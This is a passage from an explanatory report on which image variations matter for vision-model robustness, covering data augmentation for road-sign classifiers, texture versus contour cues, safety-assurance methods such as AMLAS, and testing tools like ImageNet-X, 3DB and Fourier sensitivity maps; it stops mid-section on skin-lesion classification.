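# Which image variations matter for the robustness of vision models: contours, textures and the testing of data augmentation

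## What it means for an image variation to matter

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "stop sign". To build one, engineers collect pictures with known labels and pass them through a network of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in the network (its weights) until most of the network's answers match the labels. The engineers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on pictures they kept out of training.

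That figure holds for pictures much like the ones in the collection. Pictures in use tend to differ because the light is worse, the lens is wet, or the object is old or half out of view. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the images differ from those in training. A common way to improve it is data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of the training images and keep the original labels, so that the model learns to tolerate the alteration. Software can make millions of copies that are blurred, recoloured, rotated or given a new surface pattern. It is harder to know which alterations affect how the model behaves in use. The best-studied case compares textures (fine repeated patterns that a viewer can recognise from a small patch) with contours (the edges and lines that bound an object or one of its parts).

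Most classifiers in this literature belong to one of two families. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, applies small filters across the image. A filter is a little grid of weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In notation close to that of Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, the value at position (i, j) in layer l is

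f_l(i, j) = σ( Σ W_l(m, n) · f_{l−1}(i+m, j+n) + b_l )

where W is the filter, b the constant and σ the non-linear function, and the sum runs over the cells (m, n) of the filter. One layer therefore combines only neighbouring values, and distant parts of the picture come together only after several layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. For each patch it computes how well that patch matches each of the patches in the image, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the patches' contents.

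Engineers usually start either kind of model with weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and continue training on pictures from their own task. Zhao and colleagues did this with ten standard designs on a road-sign collection of over a million images. The designs reached similar accuracy. ResNet50, an older CNN, reached 92.6%, a plain vision transformer reached 92.4%, and ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, reached 94.3%.

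### Strength and sensitivity

A dimension of variation is one way in which images can differ and which someone can change by degrees. Write x for an image and T(x, s) for the same image after a change of strength s, where s runs from 0 to 1 and T(x, 0) = x. Haze makes an easy example. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, a method for checking classifiers against natural disturbances, blended every pixel with a haze colour c:

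T(x, s) = (1 − s) · x + s · c

At s = 0 the picture is as it was, and at s = 1 nothing remains but flat colour.

Now let f be the classifier and y the correct label. Accuracy at strength s is

A(s) = the share of test images for which f(T(x, s)) = y

and the sensitivity of accuracy is the drop A(0) − A(s). One can also ignore the labels and count how often the answer changes, that is, the share of images for which f(T(x, s)) differs from f(x). A model whose output never changes is invariant to the variation. The two measures need not agree, since a model that swaps one wrong answer for another has changed its output at no cost in accuracy. Nor is a flat curve always good news. In the DeepCert tests, on seven classes of German speed-limit sign, one class was almost immune to haze. The reason was that both CNNs under test gave that class as their answer to a blank, fully hazed image.

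Sensitivity depends on both the model and the variation. Of the six small networks that Paterson and colleagues compared, the most accurate on clean images (98.8%) fell behind a very similar network (98.4%) once haze strength passed about 0.7. The second network also did better when they altered contrast. A third was fairly robust to haze but handled contrast changes poorly. Ranking the networks by accuracy on clean images would not have revealed these differences.

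The strength s has no common unit across variations, so a steeper curve for haze than for blur does not by itself make haze the greater danger. The name of a variation can also mislead. The contrast transformation in DeepCert makes bright parts brighter and dark parts darker, whereas dusk usually reduces contrast, so an engineer worried about dusk would learn little from that curve.

Accuracy is also a fairly coarse measure, because a model can stay mostly right while relying less on the object it is classifying. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) rendered synthetic road signs at three levels of motion blur and ran a CNN on them. Their robustness score, which counts correct answers, fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and then 0.84. They also estimated which pixels supported the model's answer. The share of that support on the sign rather than the background fell from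 0.74 to 0.63 and then 0.58.

### Four questions about a road sign

Engineers training a road-sign classifier for a car have to decide which image variations to cover with data augmentation. The usual training set in Europe is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training and 12,630 test images in 43 classes according to *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021). On the road, dirt and faded paint change the surface texture of some signs, and fading also shifts their colour. A bent plate distorts a sign's contours, and a branch in front of the sign interrupts them. At dusk, every sign loses colour and contrast.

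Whether an image variation matters involves four separate questions. Augmentation makes sense only when the variation occurs in use, the label should stay the same under it, the model responds to it, and the training data doesn't already cover it.

Maintenance records are a natural place to find out which variations occur on real traffic signs. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) lists sun-fading, dents, warped plates and branches across a sign's edge, among many other conditions. Mok, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, labelled 970 pairs of photographs from the records of National Highways, a British road authority. Their defect categories include aged, dirty, deformed and vandalised sign faces. The photographs establish that such defects exist but not how common they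 are, because Mok and colleagues curated the set, and its mix of signs will differ from what a camera records in traffic.

Whether a road sign should keep its label after a variation depends on the sign and on traffic law, and measuring the model cannot settle it. Mirror-image copies are a routine augmentation for photographs of animals, but a mirrored "no left turn" sign has a different meaning. When Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, added flipped copies to a road-sign training set, accuracy fell by 6.78%, which they attributed mainly to the asymmetry of signs. Sielemann and colleagues left flips out for this reason.

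The same 2017 experiments show why the model's response must be tested separately. Temel and colleagues applied twelve kinds of disturbance, each at five levels, to real sign images. Severe blur lowered every method's accuracy by at least 27%. Severe darkening lowered it by a few percent at most, because a preprocessing step had already evened out the brightness before the images reached the classifier. Dusk occurs daily and does not change what a sign means, but training these models on darkened copies would have improved them little. The methods were shallow by current standards, and a darkening filter from an effects program only roughly imitates real dusk, with its sensor noise and headlights. The numbers should therefore not carry over to a modern system, but the reason for testing the model's response separately still applies.

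Coverage is the easiest of the four to overlook. The German benchmark consists of daytime images, as Temel and colleagues note, so it does not cover dusk. Models also struggle with small, distant signs, but probably not because of a gap in coverage. All the models that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on crops under 30 × 30 pixels, with ResNet50 dropping from 92.6% to 87.7%. The training images came from the same sources as the test images, so they presumably included plenty of small crops, besides the blurred copies the team had added. When the digits on a sign have shrunk to a few pixels, a sharper camera might help more than additional blurred copies.

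The right answers to all four questions make augmentation reasonable, but it can still fail to improve accuracy. Temel and colleagues took 20 large images of each sign and added versions with eleven kinds of disturbance to the training set, and average accuracy fell by 0.45%. They point out that the undisturbed originals were already in the training set. Simulated images with new angles and lighting did better, raising accuracy in 72 of 84 combinations of method and disturbance.

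### How effort goes to waste

Suppose the road-sign classifier scores 98% on clean signs, and the engineers somehow know how common each problem is and how much it lowers accuracy. Suppose also that no sign has two problems at once. The figures below are invented.

| Variation | Share of signs in use | Accuracy lost on those signs | Accuracy lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt or faded paint (texture) | 30% | 2 points | 0.6 points |
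| Bent or partly hidden (contour) | 8% | 20 points | 1.6 points |
| Dusk (colour and contrast) | 15% | 4 points | 0.6 points |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Anyone looking through a folder of road photographs would notice dirt and fading first, and good tools exist for imitating them. Sielemann and colleagues, for example, trained a generative network on more than 200 worn signs so that it could add realistic wear to clean templates. If the engineers do the same and the augmentation works perfectly, they recover 0.6 of the 2.8 points. But signs behind branches, the larger source of error, are recognized no more reliably than before. The engineers may well miss this if they check their work on artificially dirtied signs, because the results there will look excellent.

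Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found a real case of this pattern in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained CNNs on distorted photographs in 16 everyday classes, then tested each network on distortions it had trained on and on others it had not. The networks consistently beat human observers on the exact distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered pixels set to black or white) scored at chance, about 6%, on uniform noise (a random amount added to every pixel). The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, though this is an informal comparison, since Geirhos and colleagues ran no human trials with salt-and-pepper noise. An engineer who wanted a network that tolerates grainy images would have gained nothing by training on the wrong kind of noise. The test images are still used, for example in *Directional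 Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), which relies on the same twelve families of distortion.

Training on one variation sometimes improves accuracy on another. Temel and colleagues trained on simulated images without haze, yet accuracy on hazy signs rose for six of the seven methods. They attribute this to haze's resemblance to blur and overexposure, which the simulated images included. But the benefit doesn't always carry over, and people can't reliably predict when it will from how similar two variations seem to them.

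### Why the answers are hard to get

One obstacle is the number of possible variations. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the open road varies in practically infinite ways, and that no one can determine every property of the world that affects a perception system. They discuss systems that locate objects in whole scenes and exclude single-label classifiers, but the cropped road signs that a classifier labels come from the same world. Any list of candidate variations will be incomplete, and some omissions will surface only after deployment.

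A single word on the list can cover several variations. "Dirt", for example, might mean dirt on the sign or dirt on the lens. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports that a dirty lens can halve the performance of systems that locate signs in a scene, but this doesn't show how mud on the sign would affect a classifier.

Variations also occur together. Mok and colleagues allowed several labels per sign because different defects often occur on the same one. An old sign is likely to be both faded and dirty, and someone may photograph it at dusk. Experiments mostly avoid this by changing one thing at a time. Temel and colleagues needed 200,040 test images to cover twelve disturbances at five levels separately. Covering every combination, with each disturbance either absent or at one of its five levels, would have required 6^12 conditions, or about 2.2 billion. The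 effect of a combination also can't be worked out by adding up the separate losses. A classifier might tolerate a faded sign because the outline is intact, and a half-hidden sign because the colours are vivid, but fail on a sign that is both.

The remaining obstacle is that people have guessed wrongly about what networks use. In the best-known example, CNNs trained on ImageNet turned out to tend to follow texture when texture and shape disagree, although many researchers had assumed that they recognised objects by shape. Even informed guesses can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues published a table of expectations, based on model design and earlier literature, that rated CNNs "medium" on unclear signs and self-supervised models (which are first trained without labels) "very high". In their own tests on small crops, three of the five self-supervised models beat ResNet50 by about two points,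 and the other two scored about four points lower than ResNet50.

### Two open challenges in safety assurance

Engineers who must argue that a system is safe run into the same difficulties. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) surveyed methods for producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. They followed the component from data collection to deployment and named the properties each stage should have. AMLAS, a later safety method from York, builds on the same scheme. They also numbered the problems for which they found no adequate method, and two of those problems are part of the question of which variations matter.

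DM08, from the data-management stage, is to understand how feature imbalance affects model performance. A data set has a feature imbalance when some values of a property are far more common in it than others. The survey's example is a model for people of all ages whose data come almost entirely from people between 20 and 40. A sign collection with hardly any bent signs has the same defect. Ashmore and colleagues observe that detecting such an imbalance is straightforward, but understanding its influence on the model is still an open problem. In terms of the four questions, an engineer can count bent signs and find that the training data do not cover them, but still not know whether the model's output changes when a sign is bent. Correcting an imbalance is a separate entry on their list, DM09.

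ML05, a challenge from the model-learning stage, is to separate the effects of different perturbations on performance. Ashmore and colleagues say this is difficult because developers commonly report one aggregate error figure, which hides how much each kind of deviation contributed to it, and because safety-critical systems mostly work in open environments, where different kinds of deviation occur together. This directly affects augmentation, because the methods in their survey require someone to identify every way the world may depart from the training data before augmentation can compensate.

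Elsewhere, the survey calls for tests that are meaningful in context, and says that for an autonomous car, robustness to image contrast means less than robustness to weather. This is sensible, since drivers never meet a change of contrast on its own, but it is in tension with ML05. Fog lowers contrast, washes out colour and softens edges all at once, so a failure in fog is useful to a safety engineer but gives little guidance on which altered copies to make. Calinescu and Paterson, who co-wrote the survey, later worked on DeepCert, which draws separate accuracy curves for haze, contrast and blur. Each curve holds everything else fixed, so none of them covers a faded sign in fog at dusk.

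## Drawing up the list of candidate variations

Engineers can start the list by writing down the road conditions in which the classifier will work, or by searching for changes to an image that alter its answers. The first method finds variations that drivers meet, but it misses any that nobody thinks of. A search can find variations that nobody thought of, although some of them never occur outside a laboratory.

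### The conditions of use

In automated driving, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The standard definition, which Abrecht and colleagues quote, covers environment, geography, time of day and road features. How detailed a description of the domain must be depends on who will use it. Someone planning a path through an intersection needs to know the lanes, traffic lights and other vehicles, while someone training a camera-based classifier also needs to know the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of objects. A description written for path planning may therefore leave out most of the variations that belong on our list.

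AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage procedure for turning such a description into requirements and evidence. It produces a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The method's home page at York, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, lists applications to wildfire detection from satellites, emergency braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment. The most recent full account is *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), whose worked example is a detector that finds and classifies road signs in video from a car.

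They begin with what could go wrong on the road. A car that misses a stop sign may cause a collision, so the detector must find any stop sign on the planned path, within 80 metres, in 95% of video frames. They translate this and two further requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The detector must then keep that score over a range of conditions, which they set through discussion with experts:

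| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

This is already a short list of dimensions of variation. AMLAS connects it to the training data through four criteria. Relevance means that the data resemble what the system will encounter. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Accuracy concerns measurement and labelling. The box around a stop sign, for instance, must enclose the whole sign even where something hides part of it. For balance, the team counts the samples in each class, merges some rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus samples of speed limit signs. Completeness requires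 samples for every viable combination of the conditions in the table. The example collection had too little heavy rain, so the team filled the gap with synthetic images.

Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. If every combination in the table were viable, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Covering each of them for all 43 classes of the German benchmark would take 74,304 images, more than the benchmark contains.

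Completeness is also easy to confuse with balance. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* gives the example of a collection of animal pictures in which the background correlates with the type of animal. Such a collection could have the same number of pictures of each animal and still be incomplete, because it lacks pictures of the animals in each other's surroundings. The same problem can arise with road signs, since deer warnings tend to stand in front of trees. Background therefore belongs on the list, although the table above has no row for it.

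The table also lacks faded colour, motion blur, viewing angle and distance, though Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues present it as a set of potential features, and AMLAS requires users to justify that their own set is sufficient. The "damage" row is a bigger problem for our purpose because it mixes bent plates with scraped paint. If accuracy falls between "minor" and "severe" damage, the engineers learn something about road safety but almost nothing about whether to bend or scratch the signs in their training images.

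Even a careful list goes out of date. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many detection data sets were put together, so a detector would generally take the rider for a pedestrian. They suggest recording data in many real situations, partly because such recordings pick up details that nobody specified. This gives the engineers a chance to notice variations missing from their list.

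### Grouping test results by attribute

Once engineers have a first list, they can label each test image with its attributes and compute accuracy separately for each group. If 5% of the signs are bent and the classifier correctly identifies 60% of those and 99% of the others, overall accuracy is still about 97%.

The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* calls this semantic testing, because the groups correspond to properties people can name. The team behind it modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to record a description of every scene along with the image. They trained a network to mark which pixels belong to pedestrians, then placed a pedestrian at many positions in one scene and scored the network at each. As expected, it did better on close pedestrians than on distant ones. But the scores were not symmetric across the scene, so something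 besides distance was affecting them.

That leftover asymmetry shows the limit of the method. According to the article, a low score for one attribute may come from several acting together, such as location, contrast and partial occlusion. Suppose our classifier does badly on dirty signs, many of which are also faded or partly behind branches. Grouping shows the engineers where the errors are, but they need another method to find out which of the three is responsible.

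### What ImageNet-X adds

Road-sign collections rarely come with such labels. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides them for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a random 12,000 training images. An annotator saw each image beside three typical members of its class and ticked whichever of sixteen factors set it apart. The factors are pose, partial view, blocking by an object, blocking by a person, multiple objects, smaller, larger, brighter, darker, background, colour, shape, texture, pattern, style and subcategory (such as a particular breed). The annotator also described the main difference in words, and software selected the ticked factor that best matched this description as the image's top factor.

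The team used these labels to examine about 2,200 models. Their measure was

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

so a value of 2 means that errors are twice as frequent as usual when the factor is present. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory lay between 2.02 and 2.11. This corresponds to roughly one error in three images, against one in six overall. The other models had much the same weak points, whatever their design or training method.

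How often annotators marked a variation was a poor guide to how difficult it was for the models. Annotators marked pose for 39,862 validation images and texture for only 878, yet the models handled pose well and texture badly. Ranking the candidates by frequency would therefore have put these two in the wrong order.

Several features of ImageNet-X's design are reasons for caution. It separates "texture", as in a sheared sheep, from "pattern", as in a striped object. Models did badly on texture and well on pattern, although both count as surface texture in this report. The typical images were those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, so the annotations record how other images differ from these, which people might not consider typical. Only one person annotated each image. The accuracy of ImageNet's original labels also varied across the factors in much the same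 way as the accuracy of the best models, so wrong labels may explain some of the apparent weakness on texture.

The groups are also small when each image has only one top factor. Texture has 283 validation images, blocking by an object has 80, and "brighter" has 45. With 45 images, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A road-sign team that labels a few hundred photographs will have this problem immediately, and should probably count its images of bent signs before calculating any statistics for them.

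Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also used the labels to study augmentation. They trained ResNet-50 repeatedly with random cropping, colour jitter (random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) or blur, changing only the strength and the random seed. Colour jitter made errors linked to colour and brightness relatively rarer, as intended, but pose became more prominent among the errors. Blur helped with texture but also hurt on pose. They call these spill-over effects. Part of the effect could be arithmetic, because the error ratio is relative. If colour errors disappear and pose errors stay the same, the ratio for pose rises. It is still sensible to keep pose on the list even when the plan is only to vary colour, and to check the model's absolute accuracy on pose before and after.

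### Changing one factor in a rendered scene

A renderer can separate the effects of dirt and fading even when the two always occur together in labelled photographs, because its user decides what changes. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and some surroundings, and chooses a set of "controls", such as rotation, zoom, background, surface texture or camera effects. The software renders many combinations, runs the classifier on each picture and logs the predictions. The user can then vary one control, or two at once, while holding everything else fixed.

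They tested ResNet-18, a small CNN with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, on objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Background alone had a large effect. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. To find out why, they rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The model recognized the mug best against skies, fields and mountains, where mugs are rare, and worst indoors and in cities. Accuracy also fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter seems to explain the results better than unfamiliar settings do. For a road sign, this suggests listing shopfronts and hoardings behind the sign as candidate variations, rather than just "background".

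Surface texture had the largest effect. Leclerc and colleagues covered objects such as teapots and hammers with animal skins, in 56 object-skin combinations, and accuracy on views that the network had previously classified correctly fell by 90 to 95%. Zebra stripes on a teapot are a far more drastic change than dirt on a sign. The result is a good reason to put texture on the list, but it doesn't show how much a realistic change in texture would reduce accuracy.

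One of their studies shows how test results can add a variation to the list that few people would have thought to include, in this case the contents of a mug. They coloured the mug's surface according to how accurate the network was when each part was visible, and noticed that accuracy fell when the camera could see inside. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so they wrote a new control that filled the mug with water, milk, coffee or a mixture. The network gave the same answer for all liquids at only 20.7% of viewpoints. One of them went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

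Controls can also interact. The network usually did well at recognising an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Separate tests of zoom and background would have missed this failure.

Some weaknesses found with rendered images may not occur with real photographs. Leclerc and colleagues tested this by modelling a real room and choosing ten rendered views per object, five that the network classified correctly and five that it did not. They then recreated each view with real objects and photographed it. The network's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases, though less reliably for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl and the mug. This is encouraging, but the match may be weaker for road signs, which are mostly reflective metal. The network also did poorly on simple renderings.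 On a plain white background in an easy pose, it recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, against 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs, and the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time, against 84%. A team that renders its own signs should therefore make sure the network recognises the clean ones before deforming them.

### Searching by spatial frequency

All of these methods need someone to name the factor, and networks can use information that no one would think to name. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet models on pictures that kept only the finest detail. The models reached 50% accuracy, even though these pictures look almost blank to a person.

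Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each a set of light and dark stripes with a certain spacing and direction. Closely spaced stripes have a high spatial frequency and carry the "finest detail", such as grain. Widely spaced stripes have a low spatial frequency and carry gradual changes, such as a shadow across the picture. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. Yin and colleagues used it to map a model's sensitivity as follows.

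1. Pick one frequency, with coordinates (i, j), and make an image U_ij that contains only that wave, scaled to length 1. (The length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.)
2. Add the wave to a test image X at a fixed strength v, with a random sign r of +1 or −1, separately in each colour channel:

   X′ = X + r · v · U_ij

3. Run the model on many such images and record the share of errors.
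4. Repeat for every other frequency at the same strength, and colour each point of a grid by its error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

Because v is the same for every point on the map, the points can be compared with each other, whereas haze and blur cannot. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

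Yin and colleagues then mapped two more models. One was trained on images with random noise added to every pixel. The other underwent adversarial training, in which the training images carry small alterations computed to mislead the model. Both were far less sensitive at high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive at the very lowest. The same trade-off appeared when the team tested the models on corruptions, which are synthetic degradations of the test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image transformations, used here without its brightness and contrast changes.

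| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast change | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |

Noise and glass blur mostly affect high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. Noise augmentation lowered the model's accuracy in fog by 18 points, but this drop is not visible in the average over all fifteen corruptions, which rose from 77 to 83.

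Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues built random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, and trained a model on it. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves on the map, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that low frequencies are harder to ignore because natural images concentrate so much of their information there. Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to that corruption, and later work looks for better measures of the distance between augmentations and corruptions.

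The map also does not separate contours from textures. Fine grit on a sign mainly changes the high frequencies and dusk mainly changes the low ones, but a sharp edge contains both. A weak region on the map shows the engineers what scale of detail to look at. They still have to find something on the road that changes the image at that scale, perhaps the shadow of a mesh fence or the artefacts of image compression.

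The map is also specific to one model. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) computed frequency sensitivity more directly, from the gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's result. They found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture. A team that replaces its network should therefore redo the map.

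### Comparing the model with people

A map of the model's sensitivity would be more useful alongside a human one, because a change that impairs the model's recognition but not people's is a good candidate for augmentation. Critical-band masking can be used to make the human map. The experimenter adds noise to one narrow band of spatial frequencies at a time and measures how much recognition suffers. The range of frequencies where noise impairs recognition is the observer's channel, the part of the spectrum that the observer uses for the task.

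Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, ran this test on people and networks with natural images. People used a channel one octave wide, meaning its upper frequency is twice its lower one, and they use the same channel to recognise letters. The networks' channels were two to four octaves wide, so the upper frequency was four to sixteen times the lower. Noise too fine or too coarse to bother people therefore still caused the networks to make mistakes.

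Channel properties also correlated with shape bias and, among adversarially trained networks, with robustness. A later section considers whether a measured bias predicts robustness. The paper suggests narrowing the channel to make networks more robust, but in its own results adversarial training increased robustness while widening the channel further, and the experiments don't establish cause and effect. The method is better supported as a source of candidate variations, because it identifies frequencies at which a person reads the sign easily and the classifier fails.

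Model metamers, by contrast, reveal changes that the model ignores. Feather and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the values at a chosen layer of a network matched those produced by a real photograph. From that layer onwards, the network treats the two images as the same. When the layer was near the end of the network, people often couldn't recognise the synthetic image.

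Metamers show that a network can be invariant to changes that people find enormous. Sensitivity tests miss this because they count errors, and here the model keeps giving the original answer. Metamers look like noise and won't occur on real roads, but they are a reason to include some changes that should alter the answer, such as swapping a digit on a speed limit sign, and to check that the model's answer changes.

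### Letting software propose the groups

Another option is to collect the model's errors and have software look for what they share. Typically, the software converts each image into a list of numbers so that similar images lie close together, then finds clusters with many errors. It then uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to describe each cluster. A description might name a variation the engineer hadn't thought of, such as "signs behind wet glass".

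It is less clear how far to trust the output. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022) tested such a method in 1,235 cases where they already knew the weak group, and it identified the group in 36% of them. That figure doesn't show what share of the reported groups are real, which a team with a new list of suggestions would want to know.

Chance alone can make many groups of images look like weaknesses. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 10% of images regardless of what they show, and the software examines 1,000 unrelated groups of 50 images. By the binomial distribution, about 25 of those groups will have an error rate of 20% or more. Each would look like a weakness, and a vision-language model would produce a plausible description of it. A proposed group is therefore only a candidate until researchers collect or render new images that fit its description and measure the error rate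 again.

### A list for the road-sign classifier

For the road-sign classifier, the methods together give something like the following.

| Candidate | What to change by degrees | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt, scratches, peeling paint | Share of the face affected, with the outline intact | Maintenance records; texture results in ImageNet-X and 3DB |
| Faded colour | Saturation and hue | Maintenance records |
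| Bent or dented plate | Depth and position of the bend | Maintenance records; half of "damage" in AMLAS |
| Branches and other obstructions | Share hidden, and whether at the edge or over the symbol | AMLAS; occlusion results in ImageNet-X |
| Dusk | Brightness, with realistic sensor noise | AMLAS |
| Glare | Angle of the light | AMLAS |
| Rain and fog | Density | AMLAS; low-frequency losses in the Fourier tests |
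| Viewing angle | Rotation away from the camera | Spill-over onto pose in ImageNet-X |
| Distance | Width of the sign in pixels | Poor accuracy on small crops |
| Motion blur | Length of the smear | Earlier tests on rendered signs |
| Background | Amount of clutter, with the sign unchanged | 3DB; the completeness criterion |
| Sign design | Older or foreign versions (no natural scale) | Relevance criterion; subcategory results in ImageNet-X |
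| Unnamed frequencies | Strength of the added wave | Fourier map of the team's own model |

"Damage" is split into two rows so that the engineers can tell a contour problem from a texture problem. The last row is a diagnostic test, not a condition the model will meet in use. If it reveals a weak band, someone has to find out what on the road could cause it. If nothing could, the row can be removed.

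A few combinations of variations should have their own rows in the list. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues propose that the final tests also include images combining conditions known to trouble human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. For this classifier, a bent sign with faded paint would be a good addition.

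## Deciding which variations should leave the label unchanged

An engineer who adds a blurred stop sign to the training set under the label "stop" is making a claim about the task, namely that a stop sign blurred this much is still recognisably a stop sign. Write f* for the correct labelling and T(x, s), as before, for image x after a change of strength s. The claim is then

f*(T(x, s)) = f*(x)

for every training image and every strength that the augmentation uses. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, prove what happens when the claim is false. If the augmentation changes the correct label of some images but keeps the old label, and the model learns the augmented training set perfectly, then the model must differ from f*, because it has learned to give the old label to images that now deserve another. Real training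 seldom reaches zero error, so this is a limiting case. But a low training error can't reveal the mistake in practice either, since it only measures agreement with the labels the engineer supplied.

The claim can be false for a whole field, or for only a few classes within it.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared fields by training the same CNN, a ResNet-50, on fifteen data sets. The only augmentations were random crops and horizontal flips. They then weakened one cue at a time in the test images. To weaken shape they cut each image into squares and shuffled them, to weaken texture they smoothed fine detail while sparing strong edges, and to weaken colour they converted the image to greyscale. (A later section covers the dispute over this method.)

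| Field | Data sets | Compared with the other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | ImageNet, Caltech101, Flowers102, Oxford-IIIT Pet, STL10 | Most dependent on shape |
| Medical images | PathMNIST (tissue), BloodMNIST (blood cells), DermaMNIST (skin), RetinaMNIST (eyes), ChestMNIST (chest X-rays) | Most dependent on colour |
| Aerial images | UCMerced, RSD46-WHU, DeepGlobe, PatternNet, AID | Most dependent on texture |

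Dividing altered accuracy by original accuracy would have been unfair here, because a guess is right half the time with two classes and hardly ever with a thousand. They therefore rescaled every score:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

where A_chance is 1 divided by the number of classes. A score of 1 means that the change did no harm and 0 means that the model was guessing. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the plain ratio is 0.67 in every case. The rescaled score is 0.66 with a hundred classes but only 0.25 with two.

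On photographs, smoothing and greyscale lowered performance only a little, while shuffling lowered it a lot. On aerial images, removing texture lowered performance on all five data sets, which makes sense when a class such as farmland consists of a surface pattern. Greyscale also lowered performance on aerial images.

The medical results were more mixed. Removing colour sharply lowered accuracy on most of the data sets but could not affect ChestMNIST, whose images are already grey. Smoothing did moderate harm to results on tissue and blood cells and little to those on skin and eyes. Even before the images were altered, the eye model's accuracy averaged over the classes was only 44%, with chance at 20%, so each point of accuracy lost changes its rescaled score by about four points.

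The photograph models in the main results started from ImageNet weights, while the medical and aerial models started from scratch, which complicates the comparison. When Burgert and colleagues also trained the photograph models from scratch, the models became more sensitive to texture and colour. Giving the aerial models ImageNet weights reduced the damage from weakened texture or colour by up to 20%. The general pattern held after both changes, so the starting weights probably explain only part of the gap between fields.

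The results suggest that random colour changes are a riskier augmentation for blood cells than for pets, but don't prove that such changes alter the correct label. A model may depend on colour because one hospital stains its slides more darkly, and in that case colour augmentation would be the right choice. If a model depends on a cue, that is a reason to check with a specialist before varying it.

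### Skin lesions and the push towards shape

Augmentations that push models to rely on shape are popular because many researchers expect them to improve robustness. In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) tested whether relying on shape suits magnified photographs of skin lesions. They used two collections, the large ISIC and the small D7P (1,011 lesions), and made a two-class version of each with only ordinary moles and melanomas.

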